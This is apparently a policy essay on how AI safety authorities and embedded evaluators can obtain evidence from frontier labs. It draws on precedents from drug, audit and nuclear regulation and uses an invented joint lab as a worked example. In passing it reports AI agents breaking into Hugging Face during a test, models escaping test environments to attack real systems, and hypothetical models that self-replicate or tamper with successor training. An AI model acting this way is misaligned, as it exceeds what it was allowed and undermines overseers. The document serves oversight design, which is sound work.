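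The safety authority in the invented joint lab could test the harness it received on day 23 in the same way. It could add 40 transcripts in which its own staff had identified an escape attempt and count how many the lab's scorer flagged. If the scorer found 38, the authority could use it with some confidence for similar attempts while still checking samples by hand. If it found 20, the lab's reported number of escapes would probably be far too low, whether or not anyone at the lab knew. If the lab showed the authority only the final scores, the authority would have to treat them as an attestation.

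## Penalties and default rules for late or withheld access

A safety authority that receives only final scores can ask the lab for the scorer's code. How quickly the lab answers depends partly on what it loses by delaying. The invented joint lab lost nothing, because the 30-day window kept running during the delay.

### Four rules for an unanswered request

A charter can deal with late evidence in four ways. It can set a deadline with no consequence for missing it. It can fine the lab for each day the evidence is late. It can let the authority draw an adverse inference, presuming that the missing evidence is unfavourable and deciding accordingly. Or it can stop the approval clock by default until the material arrives, as the European Commission does in merger reviews when companies fail to supply information it has formally demanded.

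Suppose the lab owes the authority some test logs on the first day of a 30-day window. There is a 20 per cent chance that the logs would lead the authority to postpone the run by 30 days, and each day of postponement costs the lab an assumed $10 million. Delivering the logs at once then has an expected cost of

0.2 × 30 × $10 million = $60 million

The table compares this with the cost of holding the logs back for the whole window.

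| Rule | Deliver at once | Hold the logs back for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline alone | $60 million | Nothing, because the run has started |
| Fine of $1 million a day | $60 million | $30 million |
| Adverse inference | $60 million | $300 million, because the authority is certain to postpone the run |
| Clock stops until delivery | $60 million | $360 million, for 30 lost days plus the risk in the logs |

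Waiting is the cheaper choice for the lab under a deadline with no penalty, and also under the fine. To change that choice, the daily fine would have to exceed $2 million, which is the chance of a postponement multiplied by its daily cost. If the lab expected to escape half its fines, the daily fine would have to exceed $4 million.

The adverse inference works here, except when the logs are worse than what is presumed. A lab whose logs would justify a six-month halt might gladly accept a presumption that sets it back one month. Stopping the clock avoids this problem because each day of delay sets the lab back a day, whatever the logs contain.

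Few managers would calculate this explicitly, but the rule still affects which job they do first. If the clock had stopped from the authority's request until it had usable material, the engineer in the invented lab would have gained nothing by preparing the run before answering. The authority asked on day 3 and had usable material on day 23, so the window would have closed on day 50 instead of day 30. Its finding on day 37 would have come 13 days before the deadline.

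### Drugs that become illegal when an inspector has to wait

Under American law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the factory's owner, operator or agent delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection, or refuses to allow one. Congress passed this provision in 2012 and extended it to medical devices in 2017. "Adulterated" usually describes a contaminated or badly made medicine. Shipping adulterated drugs across state lines is illegal, so obstructing an inspection can make even a well-made drug illegal to ship.

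The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of conduct that may fall into these categories, and of explanations the agency might accept. The guidance is not legally binding.

| Conduct that may make the product adulterated | Explanation the FDA might accept |
|---|---|
| Missing the FDA's deadline for handing over records | The request is very large, or the records are stored elsewhere |
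| Keeping the inspector out of a working production area until a later date | The inspector has not yet followed the factory's gowning procedures |
| Leaving the inspector in a conference room, without documents or the right staff, for so long that it disrupts the inspection | Minor delays while staff try in good faith to help |
| Removing columns from a spreadsheet, or locking it so that the inspector can't sort or search it | No specific example given |

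These examples cover much more than refusing inspectors entry. A factory can also be penalised for sending only some of the records, or for redacting information the FDA is entitled to see. An AI lab that sent its safety authority a million log entries as page images without timestamps would be doing something close to locking the spreadsheet.

The company has to explain the delay and should agree with the FDA on how long it will last. This is better than the arrangement for the Justice Department's inspector general, who had to appeal to the department's leaders each time the FBI's lawyers objected. But the FDA's guidance doesn't set a number of days, so a company and an FDA inspector can still disagree about how long a delay is reasonable.

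The FDA used the provision in a July 2013 warning letter to the drug maker Wockhardt. At a Wockhardt factory in India, an FDA inspector noticed torn-up raw data records in a waste area and asked for them. An employee brought about 20 papers, but not the ones the inspector had seen, and the inspector later found that somebody had moved the torn records to a different bag. The FDA treated this as limiting the inspection. It had already restricted imports from the factory in May, and the letter also described serious faults in how the factory made and tested its drugs, so the case can't show what the access provision would have achieved alone.

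The provision combines an adverse inference with a default, so the law treats the product as bad without proof. But shipments stop only if the company gives in or the FDA acts, for instance by asking a court to seize the goods or detaining them at the border. A company that expects the FDA to do nothing may therefore still decide to wait.

### Auditors who cannot finish

When a scope limitation leaves a financial auditor without evidence that might reveal a material error, the auditor's response depends on how much of the accounts the error could affect. An error is material if it is large enough to affect investors' decisions. If the possible error is confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that excludes that part. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims, which means giving no opinion.

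The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor qualified or disclaimed its opinion because evidence was missing. A company that keeps records from its auditor therefore can't file a valid annual report, and may eventually lose its listing. The auditor doesn't have to prove fraud or go to court for this to happen.

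The case of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how much investors can learn from such a statement. After press reports of false accounting, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether a large part of the revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real, and that Wirecard had delivered some documents late or not at all. The shares lost about a quarter of their value that day. In June Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the latest accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY had approved the accounts for years, so the rule protects investors only when an auditor is willing to use it.

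Investors who assume the worst, as Wirecard's rightly did, can be mistaken. In October 2024 EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, because it was no longer willing to rely on what management told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A committee appointed by the company's board then found no evidence of misconduct by management, and a new auditor approved the accounts in February 2025 but reported weaknesses in the company's internal controls. Super Micro needed that approval to keep its listing, even if nobody declared its accounts false.

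American courts restrict adverse inferences for this reason. Since 2015, a federal judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. The Department of Commerce has more discretion when it investigates foreign companies for selling goods too cheaply in the United States. It may draw an adverse inference against a company that did not cooperate to the best of its ability, even if the company did not intend to deceive, and this usually leads to a higher import duty.

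The courts' version would seldom help a safety authority, which could rarely prove intent. The trade version fits better, but it could lead the authority to find a model dangerous because a busy archivist made a mistake. Stopping the clock avoids this problem because the authority can refuse to approve a run without claiming to know what the missing logs contain.

### Eleven years of fines and threats over Chinese audit papers

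The United States has tried both a fine and a default rule in response to Chinese limits on audit inspections. Since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors of companies whose shares trade on American exchanges, including foreign ones. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and state secrets.

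In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms, which had refused to hand over working papers for its fraud investigations. The firms said Chinese law forbade them to share the papers. In 2015 each paid $500,000, a small sum for firms of their size. The payments could not change Chinese law, and the PCAOB still could not inspect the firms.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the SEC began to publish a list of affected companies, which soon had more than 100 names.

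China signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022. The agreement let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, read complete working papers, keep the information it needed, and interview any staff involved. These terms address most of the ways a liaison can filter an inspection. PCAOB inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the PCAOB said it had received full access, and it withdrew its earlier finding.

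The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, covered eight audits by two firms. Seven of the eight had serious deficiencies, so investors had gone without useful information. This does not prove that anyone had blocked access to hide the problems, because first inspections often turn up deficiencies.

Ten years of negotiation and a fine had achieved very little, but full inspections began within two years of the new law. Other things changed during those years, including relations between the two governments, but the threatened ban is the most likely reason for the agreement. The threat also had drawbacks. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which took them out of the PCAOB's reach.

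Congress has since shortened the period from three years to two. The threat remains because the PCAOB can make a new finding if China obstructs it again.

The ban would have fallen on companies and shareholders who had not refused anything themselves, but it could work because China's government cared what happened to them. A joint AI lab could face a similar problem if one member government withheld records held on its territory. Stopping the lab's training run would pressure that government only if it wanted the run to go ahead.

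### Fines in European and American AI law

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on fines. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the Commission wants and the deadline. If the answer is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

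Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores a demand, gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or withholds access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' turnover, so a company that would lose a month of sales by disclosing a problem might lose less by paying the maximum fine. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in some circumstances, but an unanswered demand does not by itself stop a release.

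The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. The bill covers a developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases.

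Auditors and verifiers would have a right to "timely" access to materials, records, staff and systems. The bill does not define "timely" in days, and Congress also left the word undefined in the inspector general's 2016 statute. A developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, but its security rules for licensed verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored". Verifiers' reports would have to describe any material limit on their access.

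This last duty resembles a scope limitation in a financial audit, but no rule like the SEC's backs it, so a developer could receive a report full of gaps and still release its model.

Under the bill, a developer that denied access would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. The class of largest developers starts at revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would equal about 22 per cent of a day's revenue for a company at that threshold, but only 2 per cent for a company ten times as large. In the example with the logs, a fine of $1 million a day makes prompt delivery worthwhile only if the chance of a postponement is below 10 per cent. The bill does not specify whether withholding ten files counts as one violation or ten.

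Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Missing evidence would not be enough for a suspension, so a developer could make one harder to justify by withholding evidence of the risk. Defying a suspension would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for denying access, and an individual who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

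Another clause, which resembles a default rule, would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. But the penalty for ignoring the clause is $10,000 a day, so a company with billions in revenue could easily pay it and carry on.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill whose two penalties have the same ratio, with up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but not after those that occur during structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's existing law did not require OpenAI to report that break-in, because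 it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Fines for late evidence, however large, have no effect when nobody is required to report the incident.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new outside-audit obligations on AI developers, including duties to give auditors access, which could have affected the audit duties Illinois adopted in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) raised a similar concern about an earlier draft, which could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers.

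On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unpassed bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, but their AI policy is still unclear.

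### When the overseer asks for too much

Stopping the clock until the lab responds gives the lab a reason to answer quickly, but it also lets the overseer hold up a project, without consequences for itself, by asking for one more file. An official who expects to be blamed for approving a dangerous model but not for delaying a safe one has good reason to keep asking. Large requests also weaken the overseer's position. The FDA, for example, accepts volume as a possible excuse for late records.

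An itemised request would limit the problem. The authority would list each item it wants, say which question each bears on, and mark the items it can't decide without. For each item, the lab would either deliver it, say that it doesn't exist, or withhold it and state the ground. Only missing marked items would stop the clock. In the example of the invented lab, the authority would mark the early checkpoints and the harness, but not the files on server-room locks.

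The European Commission's request to Facebook was much less precise. In May 2020 it ordered the company to hand over documents containing certain search terms, under threat of an €8 million daily penalty. Facebook objected that the terms would also catch employees' medical details and other private matters. In October the president of the EU's General Court suspended the order for sensitive personal documents until the Commission set up a virtual data room, where a few of its officials could examine the documents with Facebook's lawyers present. The court rejected Facebook's wider challenge in May 2023, three years after the order. A narrower request might have avoided some of the dispute, although Facebook could have fought that too.

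When a lab won't open up the model's internals, Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating for extra queries or computing power instead. An authority should refuse such an offer if it suspects the lab of returning false data, because extra queries alone did not expose substituted answers in their experiments.

Marking the decisive items requires a materiality test, which financial auditors have long used. They often start from a percentage of profit, such as 5 per cent, and then consider whether a smaller error could still matter. An AI authority has no comparable measure. It could ask whether the worst plausible content of an item would change its decision, but it would have to answer before seeing the item. The lab should not make that judgement, because almost everybody there would have thought the small run filed under "debugging" was immaterial. Auditors apply their test consistently enough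 for it to be useful, but nobody has shown that people can do the same with training logs.

### When waiting does harm

A default can also delay something valuable when nobody is at fault. In October 2020 the FDA put off its decision on Rolontis, a drug that helps chemotherapy patients avoid infections, because pandemic travel restrictions kept its inspectors away from the factory in South Korea. Inspectors visited in 2021 and found deficiencies, and the FDA rejected the application that August. It approved the drug in September 2022.

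The deficiencies make it hard to call the first delay pointless, but the FDA could not have known about them when it decided to wait. Patients had similar drugs available, so waiting did less harm than it would have for a unique treatment. An AI lab might make a similar argument about a model that would help defend hospitals against hackers.

Two limits on stopping the clock would reduce the harm. The clock should stop only while the lab is causing the delay, and run again while the authority analyses what it has received, so that each side bears the consequences of its own delay. The stop should also apply only to the step that depends on the missing evidence. The lab could, for example, go on preparing data while a dispute over the harness delayed the start of training. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives takes a similar approach to emergency orders, which could restrict particular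 uses of a model instead of the whole model.

Stopping an approval clock puts no pressure on a lab that no longer needs approval, so once a model is in use, an authority needs permissions that expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, for instance after a major change to the system. If the lab could use a model internally only while it had a current finding, it would again have a reason to supply the evidence for the next one.

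### Courts and fast rulings

Litigation can weaken any of these rules, but it weakens fines the most. A company that challenges a fine usually keeps working while the case goes on, and may consider three more years of work worth the legal fees. If the rule stops the clock instead, the company needs a quick ruling. The House bill addresses this problem by keeping emergency orders in force during a challenge. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The bill has no comparable procedure for evidence withheld from a verifier, who would have to refer the matter to the attorney general. Its 30-day review of redactions covers only what the public may read.

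A charter could instead send disputes over access to an arbitrator. Since 1998, British law has let either side of most construction contracts take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides it within 28 days. The loser must comply at once but can reopen the matter in court. The scheme shows that a binding decision can come quickly even in a technical dispute, but it mostly deals with money, which a court can order repaid. If an arbitrator wrongly let the authority's staff read a lab's trade secret, a court couldn't undo that.

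The arbitrator would therefore need to see disputed material before the authority does and have the expertise to understand it. No AI lab has tested such an arrangement, so there is less evidence for it than for itemised requests or materiality tests. The arbitrator would also have to rule faster than British adjudicators. In a 30-day window, a 28-day ruling on the harness would leave the authority two days to run its tests, unless the window were also paused during arbitration.

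## Resident inspectors, embedded evaluators and independent tools

Many disputes over late evidence would not arise if overseers could collect the evidence themselves. Oversight of American nuclear power plants has worked roughly this way since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, stations inspectors, usually at least two, at each site, where they work every day.

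### An office inside the plant

The plant's owner gives these resident inspectors an office, but the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The rule entitles them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", as quoted in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. They must identify themselves and follow the plant's precautions for security, radiation and personal safety. At power reactors, the owner must also ensure that employees and contractors don't tell others that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. Mine law forbids advance notice of an inspection, but the nuclear rule also covers inspectors who are already on site.

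The comparison with employees is more useful than a word like "timely", because an inspector kept waiting at a door can ask whether an engineer would have waited too. An NRC paper on the rule shows that the agency reworded the clause to stress this equivalence after commenters on the draft recommended it.

The wording did not prevent every argument. An early interpretation, apparently from a plant operator and quoted in another NRC document, held that an inspector who came outside normal hours might have to wait for an escort, and that this "minor delay" did not conflict with the rule. In *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the NRC lawyer Bachmann (1980) also considered plants that wanted inspectors to complete a training programme. If regular employees need the same training or escort, the inspector has equivalent access even though it is not immediate.

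### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining roughly a centimetre thick, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the cooling water. Water containing the acid had been leaking through a cracked nozzle for years, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant.

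An NRC task force concluded later that year that the plant's owner and the agency could have prevented the damage. The owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and neither it nor the NRC had properly followed up reports of similar leaks elsewhere. The NRC had also failed to combine the information it already had into a sound assessment of the plant.

Some of that information came from the plant itself, where boric acid repeatedly coated air coolers inside the reactor building and clogged the filters of radiation monitors. GAO found in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about the clogged monitors and the deposits on the lid but did not realise that these could be signs of serious corrosion. They therefore did not fully report them to NRC colleagues who might have recognised the danger.

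The lid was also hard to examine, because nobody could inspect it while the reactor was running, and when the plant shut down to refuel, a structure above the lid left only small openings to look through. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, which gave the inspectors less reason to be suspicious. In 2006 the plant's owner admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements in 2001 to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely keep running past the end of that year, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

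The residents therefore had a right of access and some of the evidence, but they lacked the knowledge to interpret it and did not pass it to people who could. The FAA had a similar problem when its flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS and its certification engineers did not. Davis-Besse shows that access alone can be insufficient, though it does not prove that resident inspectors are useless, since leaks they notice early rarely become famous. An assessor inside an AI lab might likewise see a monitoring system restart twice a day for a year and regard it as a nuisance.

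### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and pledged to let independent observers evaluate the most powerful ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz. Boise State Public Radio reports that Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The terms OpenAI announced in November, which included a list of approved staff, gave its assessors much less access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

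Later that month, Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

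Accenture has the staff for a large programme, but it also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the partnership conflicts with this condition. None of this shows that Faculty would soften a finding, but a finding that angered Anthropic would risk losing Accenture other business as well as the evaluation fee.

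On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

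METR's team is in the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest. SecureBio started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access afterwards. Starting with limited access is reasonable when two organisations don't know each other, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to please the lab, which decides who moves up.

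Even METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their data, and sharing a lawyer's advice with outsiders can weaken its protection in court. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally seek to share such details after internal approval if the stakes justify it, but this helps only if the evaluator knows enough to ask.

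### Testing before there is a final model

Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators in September. It says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, and that testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo gives three reasons, some stronger than others.

Some of the worst harm could happen inside the company long before a release, so a test shortly before release would come too late to prevent it. For example, a model that engineers already use for their own work might start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

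Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. Outside testers can't observe this through an API. They may learn a good deal from documents, but a written procedure describes what staff should do, not necessarily what they do.

Apollo's third reason for embedding evaluators, evaluation awareness, supports the practice less directly. A model may recognise a test at any stage of training, wherever the evaluator works. But an embedded evaluator can read records of the model's work for employees, during which the model has less reason to suspect a test.

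Apollo Research has an interest in the matter, because it does this kind of work and has since joined OpenAI's programme. In a separate argument for outside reviews of training runs, it concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than outsiders could. It answers that evaluators can specialise in detecting deception and spread that knowledge across several companies, provided such reviews become normal. Davis-Besse shows why spreading knowledge between sites would help and why it might not happen. The NRC oversaw every American plant and had reports of similar leaks elsewhere, but the people at Davis-Besse did not connect those reports with the powder they saw there.

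### How METR worked with four companies

METR had tried a way of getting information about internal models before the pledges. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR examined the risk of a company's own agents running without human knowledge or permission, and did not tie the work to the release of a particular model.

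Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, as well as a public report. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

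A company could also withdraw at any point before it approved its information, and METR would not tell the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the process, including its decision to let companies withdraw without public notice and its reluctance to contest some redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

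These concessions probably helped persuade four competitors to take part in something unprecedented. They would work badly for a permanent authority, because a company would be most likely to leave silently when the findings were worst.

METR's other work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary even between the same two organisations.

| Work | Time | What METR could use | Company's power over the text |
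|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (four companies) | One-month assessment window | Internal models, chains of thought and information on internal use | Redact non-public facts or leave silently |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release | 10 business days of model access | Programming interface for testing the model's abilities | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR signing off the final text |
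| Study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 12 August to 29 October | Data on training, computing and unreleased models, and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Announced on 15 October | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams can | Redact narrow categories, but no veto |

The test of Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) called preliminary, covered among other things whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The longer study addressed a related question with much better data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

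METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would be commercially damaging and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. His argument is plausible, and stronger than an ordinary trade-secret claim. But it lets the company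 withhold the most from the public when AI is advancing fastest, and outsiders cannot judge how useful the missing details would be to a rival.

Some weeks before this study appeared, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on experts' opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Apollo, by contrast, suggests that a trusted outsider could review sensitive material and report only the conclusion.

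How much the public needs to see depends partly on the overseer's powers. METR cannot stop a project, so its influence depends on whether readers believe it. A safety authority that could block a training run would need to see the full evidence itself, but it could protect people even if it published only a summary. Someone outside the lab would still have to check the authority's judgement. In the joint lab, cleared experts from the member governments could do this.

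### Leaks, stolen models and faulty test environments

Embedded evaluators learn things that would be valuable to a competitor. Anthropic keeps METR's embedded team separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for assessors that cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Such rules remove some of the advantage of working with several labs, because an evaluator who has seen a warning sign at one company may not be free to mention it at another.

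A leak of a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, would be worse, because whoever copies the file can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Evaluators can be an easier target than the lab. METR (2026) disclosed in August that outsiders had attacked its systems twice that year. In March they stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near-misses and spent more on security.

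The attacks give labs a good reason to keep weights and raw training records on their own hardware. Evaluators can still work on a locked-down computer in the lab's office without a copy of the model, so the attacks are a weak reason to exclude them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to look inside models, and treat protecting evaluators and protecting the developer's data as parts of the same problem. However, when evaluators work on the lab's hardware, the lab still controls part of the test.

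Independent test software can also cause accidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and found three in which its models had reached real computer systems from the test environments of outside companies. In a separate OpenAI test run with the evaluation firm Irregular, the model could reach the public internet although its instructions said it could not. The model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

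Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one fault in a test scenario, and fixed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company's precautions apply fully to partners that use their own harnesses for cyber tests. These partners often work with reduced safeguards, so they can do more damage by mistake than an ordinary customer could. A lab is therefore sensible to check an evaluator's harness before a hacking test, provided the check covers containment and not which questions the evaluator may ask.

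### Who does the work and who pays

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, so the six at Anthropic are more than 12 per cent of its staff. Sending teams of the same size to all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would occupy about half its staff.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called the independent researchers' access at Anthropic a real step but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents that any employee can open. His firm sells security services, so he may have a commercial interest in this criticism, but the Hugging Face investigators also struggled to keep up with the material from a single incident. The six might do much better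 if they pick a few questions and ignore most of what they are entitled to read.

People who share an office with the engineers they assess may also come to like and trust them. Some closeness is useful, because a friendly engineer will explain more than a hostile one. The NRC limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant, so it loses experience each time someone leaves.

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. It said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donations make METR less dependent on the labs, but donors can have ties to the labs too. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff.

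The law requires US nuclear plants to pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but the Commission hires and pays the inspectors. This avoids some of the conflict of interest in industry-funded oversight, because a plant can't reward a lenient inspector with more work or end the contract of a strict one.

### Working arrangements for the invented authority

The terms below are an original draft for the joint lab in the earlier example. No lab or government has adopted them as a set, although most have a precedent.

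The authority's staff get read-only accounts on the register of training runs, the logs and the test results, as quickly as a new engineer would. They can search and copy files within a secure workspace at the lab. Personal data and lawyers' advice are off limits, and the charter lists any other exceptions in advance, such as a member government's classified files.

The lab's security staff will need a record of what the authority opens, in case of a leak. If managers can read that record, they will know what the authority is looking for. A security officer who reports to the member governments would therefore keep the record and open it only if someone suspects a leak. The authority would occasionally ask a randomly chosen engineer to repeat one of its searches, to check whether the engineer's account returns more results than its own.

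**Reserved compute.** The authority has a fixed share of the lab's computing power that it can use without asking. Suppose it runs 300 tasks with a budget of 100 million tokens each, or 30 billion tokens. At 40 million tokens a minute, OpenAI's original limit for the Hugging Face investigators, the work takes 12.5 hours. At one million a minute it takes nearly 21 days, so a low limit can use up most of the authority's 30-day window without the lab refusing anything.

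The authority maintains its own test harness between training runs so it can start testing at once. It also runs some tasks in the lab's harness and investigates any large differences between the two sets of results. The model stays on the lab's servers. Before any hacking test, the lab may check that the test environment is closed. The authority records the exact configuration in case someone discovers a fault months later.

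**Random samples from complete lists.** The lab lists every training run, however small. The authority draws random samples from the list and compares it with the lab's computing bills to find missing runs. An engineer could still file a run under "debugging", but could not leave it off the list for being small.

Any employee may speak to the authority without asking permission or telling a manager, and the lab may not punish them for it. The authority treats what it hears as a lead and looks for confirmation in the logs. Employees may bring a colleague or a lawyer, but the lab can't send one.

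Some items, such as checkpoints in archive storage, will still need a request. A public log records the date of each request, the date the item arrived in usable form and any reason for withholding it. The log describes what was requested only after the decision on the run, since an earlier description could reveal the tests.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Closest precedent | What it cannot fix |
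|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only accounts | Delay, gatekeeping | NRC residents and METR's team at Anthropic | Events that nobody recorded |
| Reserved compute | Delay, dependence | OpenAI's raised usage limit for the Hugging Face investigators | The time people need to interpret results |
| Independent harness | Dependence | METR's own harness in its tests of OpenAI's models | A lab that serves the wrong checkpoint |
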